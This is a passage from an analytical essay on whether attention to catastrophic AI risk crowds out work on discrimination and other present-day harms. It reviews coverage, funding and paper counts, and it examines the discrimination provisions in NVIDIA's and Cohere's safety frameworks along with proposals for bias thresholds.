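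These shares put a rough limit on how much coverage of present-day harms existential risk could have displaced. If journalists had replaced every story about existential risk with one about present-day harms, the share of North American coverage devoted to those harms would have risen by less than seven percentage points. This limit applies to the number of stories, not their prominence. A front-page warning from a Nobel laureate probably influences a minister more than several inside-page reports about welfare software.

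Journalists also seem to focus more on present-day harms than researchers do. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared news coverage with the academic papers behind the MIT Risk Repository, a catalogue of AI risks. Misinformation ranked seventh in the papers, 46% of which mentioned it, and was more prominent in the news. Misuse by malicious people ranked third in the papers and second in the news.

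Swoboda and colleagues take their evidence on funding from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who worked in AI governance and was closer to the safety side. Grunewald found that the Ford Foundation, a major funder of AI ethics groups, kept giving after extinction risk from AI became a public topic that spring. Ford gave Joy Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, a rise from about $114,000 to $443,000 a year. Its grants to DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. The MacArthur Foundation also funded such groups in 2023, but Grunewald did not know whether it did so before or after the spring. On 1 November 2023, as the Bletchley summit opened, ten American philanthropies announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's effects on the public.

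Grunewald also looked at Google searches. Interest in "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" grew after the spring of 2023. In a statistical model of the search data, more interest in existential risk was associated with somewhat less interest in copyright and somewhat more in the Algorithmic Justice League. For most other topics, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. The model controlled for general interest in AI, which could raise both, but assumed they had no other common cause, which Grunewald acknowledged was inaccurate. This evidence is now dated. It rules out a sudden collapse in support for AI ethics in 2023, but not a slower decline, since grants take months to approve and donors' priorities can take years to change.

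Later pledges do not suggest a slow collapse in ethics funding either. In October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme to give the public more influence over AI. However, the pledged money may not all be paid, and there seems to be no year-by-year comparison of ethics and safety funding.

Much of the money for safety research and for work on present-day harms comes from different donors. A philanthropist who funds safety research to prevent extinction would probably not have given that money to DAIR, and might have spent it on pandemics or malaria. Displacement is more plausible where one body, such as a science ministry, a university department or an AI company, pays for both.

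Companies have cut ethics staff. Twitter dismissed most of its machine-learning ethics team in November 2022, and Microsoft closed its ethics and society team during its mass layoffs in early 2023. Both cuts came before industry leaders signed the extinction statement in May 2023, so the statement cannot have caused them. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team it had set up to work out how to control superintelligent systems. Pressure to save money and release products seems to have hurt both ethics work and work on superintelligence safety, which makes it a more likely cause of the ethics cuts than fear of extinction.

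### What researchers publish

The most detailed evidence on research comes from Silva and Serena Oduro, who in November 2026 published a count of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used a language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, as mainly about ethics, safety, reliability or something else. A longer second check removed papers in which ethics or safety was only a side issue.

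Safety papers increased from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers at the conferences Silva and Oduro counted. They describe this as safety overtaking ethics, which held steady at 5% to 7%. But their counts also show that ethics papers increased from 318 to 1,213, and from 4.6% to 6.0% of the total, as the conferences grew from 6,946 papers to 20,160. Safety and ethics both gained share from papers on other subjects, which fell from 94.9% to 87.6% of the total.

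In terms of share of papers, then, safety grew at the expense of ordinary machine learning, not ethics, though ethics might have grown faster without it. Ethics did less well at the seven general conferences on machine learning and language, where it had 4.2% of the papers in 2025 and safety had 6.4%. But ethics researchers were not retreating to their own conferences. The share of their papers at the three specialist ethics venues fell from 40% in the first three years to 32% in the last three.

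Silva and Oduro's more surprising result is that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, dealt with scheming by models, tests for dangerous abilities, methods for controlling untrusted models, or biological risk. Only one dealt mainly with biological risk, which nearly every framework covers. Almost three-quarters of the safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

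Research on catastrophe was rare at the conferences, so it is hard to argue that it crowded out ethics there. Critics could reply that the count excludes company reports and institutes' websites, where tests for dangerous abilities tend to appear. They could also reply that fear of catastrophe may motivate work that never mentions it, since many people who study the inner workings of models hope their methods will one day expose a deceptive one. But a company that sells a chatbot needs attack tests and better training whether or not it believes in superintelligence, and Silva and Oduro link the growth of such work to the release of chat models. The number of safety papers rose fastest between 2023 and 2024, from 160 to 580. This was soon after both the launch of ChatGPT and the open letters about extinction, so the timing cannot separate the effects of commercial demand and fear of catastrophe.

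They also counted the abstracts that mention harm to people or social groups. These were 11% of safety papers and 78% of ethics papers, and the safety figure barely changed as the field grew. Part of the gap comes from a coding rule that did not count catastrophic risk or "harmful content" in general as harm to people, so a paper on preventing an AI-assisted epidemic could count as not mentioning any. The rest reflects a real difference between the fields. Several papers in the collection found that filters for toxic language and training methods meant to make models safer work badly for racial minorities, especially speakers of African American English. These findings were presented as ethics research, so safety researchers who read only safety papers could miss harm caused by their own methods. This kind of neglect could happen even if ethics research were fully funded.

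The counts are also limited because the model read only titles and abstracts, so it missed anything that appeared only in the body of a paper. In 85% of cases, a second language model agreed with the first on whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. After allowing for chance, the two agreed less well on whether safety or ethics was central enough for a paper to stay in the count. One of the two researchers settled the disagreements alone.

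The definition of safety matters most. Silva and Oduro used the narrow one found in companies' frameworks, whereas Roytburg and Miller, who counted papers from many of the same conferences, included robustness and most work on explaining models. Silva and Oduro put only 27% of the 1,882 papers they compared from Roytburg and Miller's safety category in their own. The two teams agreed on 81% of the ethics papers. Over the whole period, Roytburg and Miller's method gives almost equal numbers of pure safety papers (2,874) and pure ethics papers (2,959), while Silva and Oduro's gives nearly twice as many ethics papers as safety papers. Safety does not appear to have driven ethics out of the field by either count.

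Roytburg and Miller's work on co-authorship addresses a different part of the question, whether the two fields compete for the same people. They found that only 16.9% of pairs made up of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five links of each other in the co-author network, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. They also describe the bridge between the fields as fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. But the figure was still 52.9% with random labels, so most of that concentration is a normal result of a few people writing many papers.

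The separation between safety and ethics research is real but moderate, and it has mixed implications for the distraction argument. If few people cross over, safety probably grew more by recruiting newcomers and machine-learning specialists than by taking researchers from ethics. However, a government that takes advice from only one group will hear little from the other, and Roytburg and Miller think each field gives policymakers an incomplete picture. Their study combines six years of papers into one network, so it cannot show whether researchers moved between the fields. Sorting the same data by date would provide direct evidence, by showing whether people who wrote about fairness before 2023 switched to safety afterwards.

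### What a test of institutions would need to measure

All the evidence so far leaves out the comparison that the displacement claim depends on, which is what an institution would have done without the catastrophic framing. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that two national science funders each spend $10 million a year on research into discrimination by AI. The first then opens a programme on catastrophic risk. Three years later it spends $12 million a year on discrimination, while the second, which opened no such programme, spends $16 million. The estimated effect of the programme, in millions of dollars a year, is:

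(12 − 10) − (16 − 10) = −4

The first funder displaced $4 million a year of research on discrimination even though it spent more on it than before. If the second funder had reached only $11 million, the same calculation would give a gain of $1 million a year, and the programme would seem to have helped. Growth in ethics funding therefore doesn't rule out displacement. The calculation works only if the two funders were otherwise similar, so a researcher would want data from many funders, including several years from before the programme opened.

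A study of displacement would also have to rule out other reasons for a change in priorities. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on neglected AI risks, suggests that legal duties, commercial interests and how easily people can identify a harm all influence which risks receive research effort. Legal duties should favour work on discrimination, because companies can be sued for discriminating. Roytburg and Miller also mention that recommendations about justice can be hard to turn into something an engineer can build. That could slow the growth of ethics at technical conferences regardless of what anyone believed about extinction.

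Within an institution, attention to catastrophic risk would most plausibly displace attention to present-day harms through the definition of "AI safety". *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes what would happen if the term covered only catastrophic harm from future systems. Projects on present harms would automatically become lower priorities, and officials would leave experts on those harms out of discussions about safety. This could happen even if everyone involved thought discrimination was important. A researcher could test this by comparing whom institutions with broad and narrow definitions hire, which evaluations they fund and whom they invite to give evidence.

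The amount of attention a harm receives also means little without a measure of how common the harm is. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) offers a starting point by comparing the risks that developers and researchers write about with recorded incidents. Malicious use accounted for more than 22% of the recorded harms, but only 17% of the risks that researchers named and 4% of those that developers named in their model documentation. The method would also work for harms from hiring systems or surveillance, but incident databases depend heavily on news reports, so they miss applicants who never learn why they were rejected.

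Britain's AI Security Institute is the obvious first case to examine because it stopped working on bias in 2025. Staffing records from before and after the change, along with officials' advice to ministers, could show whether people who had studied bias moved to other subjects, and whether the reason was concern about catastrophic risk or a wish to please the US government.

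## Proposals to widen the frameworks, and the case for keeping them narrow

Any company can include discrimination in its safety framework, whatever effect concern about catastrophe has had on budgets and attention. NVIDIA and Cohere already have, but neither has written a rule that would stop a model's release solely because it was found to discriminate.

### How NVIDIA deals with discrimination

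NVIDIA makes most of the chips that AI developers use, and it also publishes models of its own. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, describe how the company assesses them. They list "at-scale discrimination" as one of four hazards that a frontier model might present, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and manipulation, and suggest looking for it with public tests such as BOLD, which checks the text a model writes for bias. NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64:

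risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Engineers then add controls, score the hazard again and compare the remaining risk with the company's principles. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* principles include nondiscrimination.

The formula favours sudden harms. An instantaneous harm gets 2 points for speed of onset, and a gradual or cumulative one gets 0.5. Suppose that an assessor gives biased hiring the top marks for frequency (4) and duration (2), and 1 each for detectability and predictability. If the harm counted as instantaneous, the score would be:

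4 × (2 + 2) × (1 + 1) = 32

As a gradual harm, it scores:

4 × (2 + 0.5) × (1 + 1) = 20

The formula also has no term for the number of victims, so "at scale" affects the score only if the assessor allows for it under frequency. In the one example that Simkin and colleagues give, disinformation scores 49, which no combination of the permitted marks can produce, so the company may not have used the formula much before publishing it.

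Silva is too generous to NVIDIA in saying that unlawful discrimination leads to mandatory review by an ethics committee. During design, NVIDIA rates each model from 1 to 5 on what it can do, where customers will use it and how independently it acts, and uses the highest of the three ratings. Models with a wide variety of undefined capabilities and agents that act without their user's approval get a 5, which requires a detailed assessment approved by an independent committee, such as the company's AI ethics committee. A general-purpose chatbot therefore needs this approval whether or not it is biased.

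A narrow model for financial services or education, where bias can deny someone a loan or a university place, may rate only a 2. Its engineers then have to document their test results, but nobody else has to approve them. NVIDIA can also lower a model's rating from 5 to 4 by testing it for a defined use and technically confining it to that use, and a business unit leader can approve a 4. Confining a general model to screening résumés could therefore remove the need for the ethics committee's approval. This rule makes sense for weapons, because a confined model is less likely to help a terrorist, but here it would reduce oversight of a model confined to a use where it can discriminate.

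The committee still gives someone responsible for ethics a say over general models, which few other companies promise. But NVIDIA publishes no score at which the committee must refuse, and the company said in August 2025 that it was not developing any frontier models.

### How Cohere deals with it

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells language models to businesses, assesses risks based on how its customers use its models. *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) separates malicious use from harmful outputs in ordinary use and rates examples of each for likelihood and severity. Its example of discrimination is a model that summarises résumés for a human resources manager. Cohere rates the likelihood as high because there is a large body of research on the problem, and the severity as high because an applicant could miss out on a job. It rates malware as unlikely among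 business customers, who usually control what their staff do with company software.

Cohere tries to prevent discrimination by rebalancing its training data, and it tests new models for bias with BOLD and publishes the results. It also counts excessive caution as a possible harm, for example if a model refuses to summarise non-English résumés more often than English ones. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, commented on Cohere's framework, which is more input from civil society than most frameworks have had.

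The rule for release is much weaker than the diagnosis. Cohere considers a model acceptable if tests show "no significant regressions" from the versions it has already launched. A model that discriminates can therefore be released as long as it discriminates no more than the last one did, and discrimination could grow over several releases if each increase is too small to count as significant. Cohere's chief scientist makes the final decision. BOLD is also a poor test of how a model handles résumés, since a model can write politely about every group and still leave out one group's achievements when it summarises.

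Many of Cohere's customers run its models on their own servers, where Cohere has no access to their data, so it relies on them to monitor the results. This protects job applicants' privacy, but it also means that the developer that takes biased hiring most seriously often cannot find out whether it is happening.

Cohere's framework leaves out the dangers that other frameworks focus on. Cohere argues that research on biological risk looked only at access to information and did not systematically compare language models with other sources such as the internet. The novice trial by Hong and colleagues later made that comparison, and its result supports Cohere's judgment about 2025 models.

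### Why both companies scored badly

The assessment that SaferAI published in December 2025 put both companies below the median.

| | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Treating risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Median of twelve | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The scoring does favor a focus on catastrophic risks. One criterion is whether a framework covers the main risks in the literature, which Stelling and colleagues list as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They leave out discrimination, although it is a major category in two of the three surveys of AI risk they cite as examples of that literature. Cohere got 10% on this criterion and NVIDIA 25%. A second criterion is whether a company has justified its exclusions, but it applies only to risks on the same list,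 so no company loses marks for ignoring discrimination.

However, the effect on the totals is small. The coverage criterion makes up half of a group of criteria worth 40% of a section that is itself worth a quarter of the total:

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25 = 5%

If Cohere had received full marks on one criterion that presupposes catastrophe, its total would have risen by 4.5 points to about 12.5%, moving it from last place to tenth. Some other criteria do too, such as those on protecting a model's weights from theft, which does not help an applicant rejected because of discrimination. But Cohere also scored zero for a policy of halting development, internal audit, a board risk committee and safe ways for staff to raise concerns, all of which would help against discrimination too.

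Cohere scored highest for giving priority to the most severe and probable risks, with 75%, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 10%. Critics who want companies to weigh how often a harm happens, as well as how bad it could be, can cite this score as an example of a safety organisation rewarding that approach.

### What a discrimination trigger would need

A threshold for discrimination would need a measure, a population, a limit and a consequence. Silva and Oduro want safeguards triggered by conditions that call for at least three different measures, and a model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. A company would compare error rates to learn whether a model performs worse for one racial group. It would examine large samples of generated text to learn whether the model reinforces stereotypes at scale. It would need the results of real decisions to learn whether the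 model disadvantages Black users in housing or employment.

The choice of population depends partly on the law. In *Potential Harms of Automated Decision-making*, the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) separates unlawful outcomes from those that are typically legal but unfair. It puts a hiring tool that excludes people by birth year in the first group, and one that prefers applicants who live nearby, and so excludes people of colour, in the second, though it notes that legal systems differ. NVIDIA's hazard is *unlawful* discrimination, so what it covers varies by country. Caste, for instance, is a protected ground in India, but US federal law does not name it.

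Setting the limit is harder still. The obvious candidate is the four-fifths rule from American employment law, which sets a floor of 0.8 for the ratio between two groups' selection rates, known as the adverse impact ratio. As an invented example, suppose a developer adopts that limit for a model that scores job applicants. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve of the same width, but Group B's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower than Group A's, a gap that would be hard to notice in individual cases. Three employers use the model with different cut-offs.

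| Employer's practice | Group A interviewed | Group B interviewed | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects only the weakest applicants | 90% | 86.0% | 0.96 |
| Interviews about half | 50% | 42.1% | 0.84 |
| Interviews only the strongest | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |

The model is the same in every row, but it passes comfortably with one employer, passes narrowly with another and clearly fails with the third. A developer that tested it at the halfway mark would release it. The disparity would then be worst at the most selective employers, which often offer the best jobs.

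The developer could test at every cut-off, but the ratio would still depend on who applies and how recruiters use the scores. An employer that recruits heavily among well-qualified members of Group B may have no gap, and a recruiter who ignores the scores may remove the gap or add a new one. The ratio can also change sharply when few people are interviewed. If 100 people from each group apply and the employer interviews ten from Group A and seven from Group B, the ratio is 0.70. One more interview for Group B would raise it to 0.80, which meets the limit.

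The ratio also doesn't show whether the model is at fault. If one group's applicants to a particular firm have less relevant experience, even a fair model will produce a gap. American law deals with this by letting the employer argue that its selection method is related to the job, which requires evidence about the job that the developer doesn't have.

A developer could avoid some of these problems by using two triggers, one before release and one after. Before release, it could give the model pairs of résumés that are identical except for a name or a dialect, so that any consistent difference in score comes from the model. If the difference exceeded a published limit, the developer would not sell the model for hiring until it had fixed the fault. After release, large customers would report their interview rates by group, and a ratio below 0.8 for several months would require the developer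 to investigate and, if necessary, suspend that use.

Even this version has gaps. Somebody still has to decide how large a difference in score is tolerable, and the same difference harms applicants more when the employer is more selective. French law largely prevents employers from recording ethnicity, so customers there could not report it. The second stage would also depend on contract terms, which the developer can enforce only if it is willing to lose a customer. But the response would be proportionate, because the developer would withdraw the model from one use without affecting anyone else's access.

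### The case for staying narrow

People who want narrow frameworks can argue that good thresholds are hard to write. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, acknowledges that setting and evaluating thresholds can be challenging even for cyberattacks, a danger that every member company covers. Hacking is also easier to test than discrimination, since a model either breaks into the target system or fails to. These difficulties are a good reason to expect a discrimination threshold to be rough, but a weaker reason to have none, because the companies included cyberattacks without waiting for a better method.

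Staff are limited too, and companies are not yet doing well on the dangers they already list. Stelling and colleagues gave measures against loss of control a median score of 6%, and no company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Staff who had to take on bias, surveillance and labour as well might do all of it badly, but most of the added work would go to different specialists, whom a large developer can hire. A virologist who designs a trial for novices would not be the person to test how a model assesses résumés. Senior managers' time would still be a limit, since the same few leaders would have to approve every decision.

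The most interesting argument for narrow frameworks is that a longer list of harms makes a framework less binding, because the company is more tempted to promise only that it will consider them. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks seem to support this. According to METR's tally, neither has capability thresholds or conditions for halting the release of a model, though NVIDIA's does have conditions for halting development. Simkin and colleagues explain that NVIDIA has too many different models to map specific controls to risks and enforce them, so engineering teams choose their own controls.

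Two companies are a small sample, and other frameworks don't fit the pattern. Naver, the South Korean internet company, covers only loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons, and has no capability thresholds either. Google DeepMind has one of the longest lists and sets thresholds for everything on it. Cohere and NVIDIA mostly sell to other businesses and were not competing to build the most capable models, which may explain their missing thresholds better than the length of their lists. But Google DeepMind's manipulation threshold is the vaguest on its list, so the argument may be right about harms that are hard to measure, even if it is wrong about long lists in general.

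California's SB 53 gives large developers a legal reason to keep their frameworks narrow. It penalises them for breaking their own frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues note that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The law concerns catastrophic risk, so a promise about hiring might fall outside it, but a company's lawyers could reasonably advise against making one while that is uncertain. The penalty makes promises more believable, but it also discourages companies from adding any that the law does not require.

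Finally, defenders of narrow frameworks can say, as Maldonado does, that discrimination should be handled by the laws on automated decisions. Such laws are better than anything a developer could write for itself, provided that governments keep them in force. The European Union has postponed its rules on hiring software and Colorado has weakened its own. In April 2025 President Trump also ordered federal agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, which the adverse impact ratio is designed to detect. Disparate impact occurs when a practice that is neutral on its face hurts one group more than another.

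### Why some critics don't want wider frameworks

Some critics would refuse a promise from a developer, even if the retreat of governments might make it seem better than nothing. Silva and Oduro object that companies design the frameworks internally, without democratic deliberation or consultation with the affected communities. Adding a bias threshold would leave that process unchanged, and might strengthen it by letting a company claim that it already deals with racism. Chen similarly warns about turning political demands into routine audits.

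Recent revisions support one of their points, that companies can withdraw voluntary commitments. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI's framework committed in February 2025 to letting outside experts test the company's safeguards, but by August said only that xAI "may" give them unredacted versions of its publications. Google DeepMind's September revision dropped numerical benchmarks from its cyberattack thresholds. Both changes concerned catastrophic risks, which the companies say they take most seriously, so a discrimination threshold would probably be at least as easy to weaken.

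There is less evidence that widening a framework would discourage legislation. California passed a law on catastrophic risk after companies had published policies on it, and based the law on those policies. If laws usually follow company policies in this way, a company that added a serious discrimination threshold might make a discrimination law more likely by showing that such a threshold is workable. The legitimacy argument would be stronger if lobbyists had cited NVIDIA's or Cohere's framework as a reason to reject a bill on hiring software, but there seems to be no record of that.

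Silva and Oduro think that dealing with anti-Blackness requires tests for discrimination but also goes beyond them, and that a paper or policy that names the problem may still do nothing for Black people. So a company could add the trigger they say is missing without addressing their larger objection, which is about who decides what counts as a catastrophe. They also acknowledge that work in AI ethics has often been ineffective because researchers misunderstood how technology works in practice.

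### Joining the two research agendas

Others want to change the research first. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led the White House's science office under President Biden, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", an editorial in *Science*. They argued that the technical agenda for AI safety was not enough on its own, and that safety depends on organisations, labour and power as well as design. They wrote that no single group of experts, especially not technologists alone, should decide which risks count and which values an AI system should serve.

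Lazar and Nelson's proposal would mainly change who approves a framework. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group now decides how the company describes each danger and whether to consult outsiders. Under the proposal, sociologists, labour specialists and representatives of the public would take part in deciding how dangers are described, and could add a danger or reject a threshold. This addresses the complaint about legitimacy better than a longer list of dangers does. It would also be slower and require the company to give up some control, which probably explains why no company has done it. Cohere took a small step this way by consulting two research bodies, but they could only comment.

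In "AI Safety for Everyone" (2025), Bálint Gyevnár and Atoosa Kasirzadeh instead propose a pluralistic definition of AI safety that includes people's different motives for working on it. They reviewed the published research and found a great deal of practical work on current systems, such as making models resistant to manipulated inputs. They concluded that tying the field to existential risk misdescribes it. Doing so may also exclude researchers who care about safety for other reasons, mislead the public, and provoke resistance to safety measures among people who doubt forecasts of existential catastrophe.

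A pluralistic definition of AI safety would change budgets and job descriptions more than corporate policy. A government institute that used it would find it harder to do what Britain's did and drop bias from its remit, and a team that studies welfare software could receive an AI safety grant. But a company could adopt the definition without changing any threshold in its safety framework.

Practical work on current systems does not necessarily address present-day harms, though, as Silva and Oduro's count of abstracts shows. A safety researcher can spend years making a chatbot harder to trick without asking whom it disadvantages. Roytburg and Miller therefore recommend shared benchmarks, venues that bring the two communities together and a mix of research methods.

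Even within the narrowest framework, safety and ethics researchers could work together on testing safeguards for language bias. When a model crosses a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks, the developer adds filters that refuse some requests, and these can make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. Safety researchers know how to build the filters, and ethics researchers have already documented this problem in toxic-language filters applied to African American English. A company could require each new safeguard to be tested on several dialects and languages before relying on it, and publish a limit on how much the rate of wrongful refusals may differ among them. Because the company controls the filter and sees the refusals in its own products, this measure would depend far less on an employer's actions than the adverse impact ratio does.
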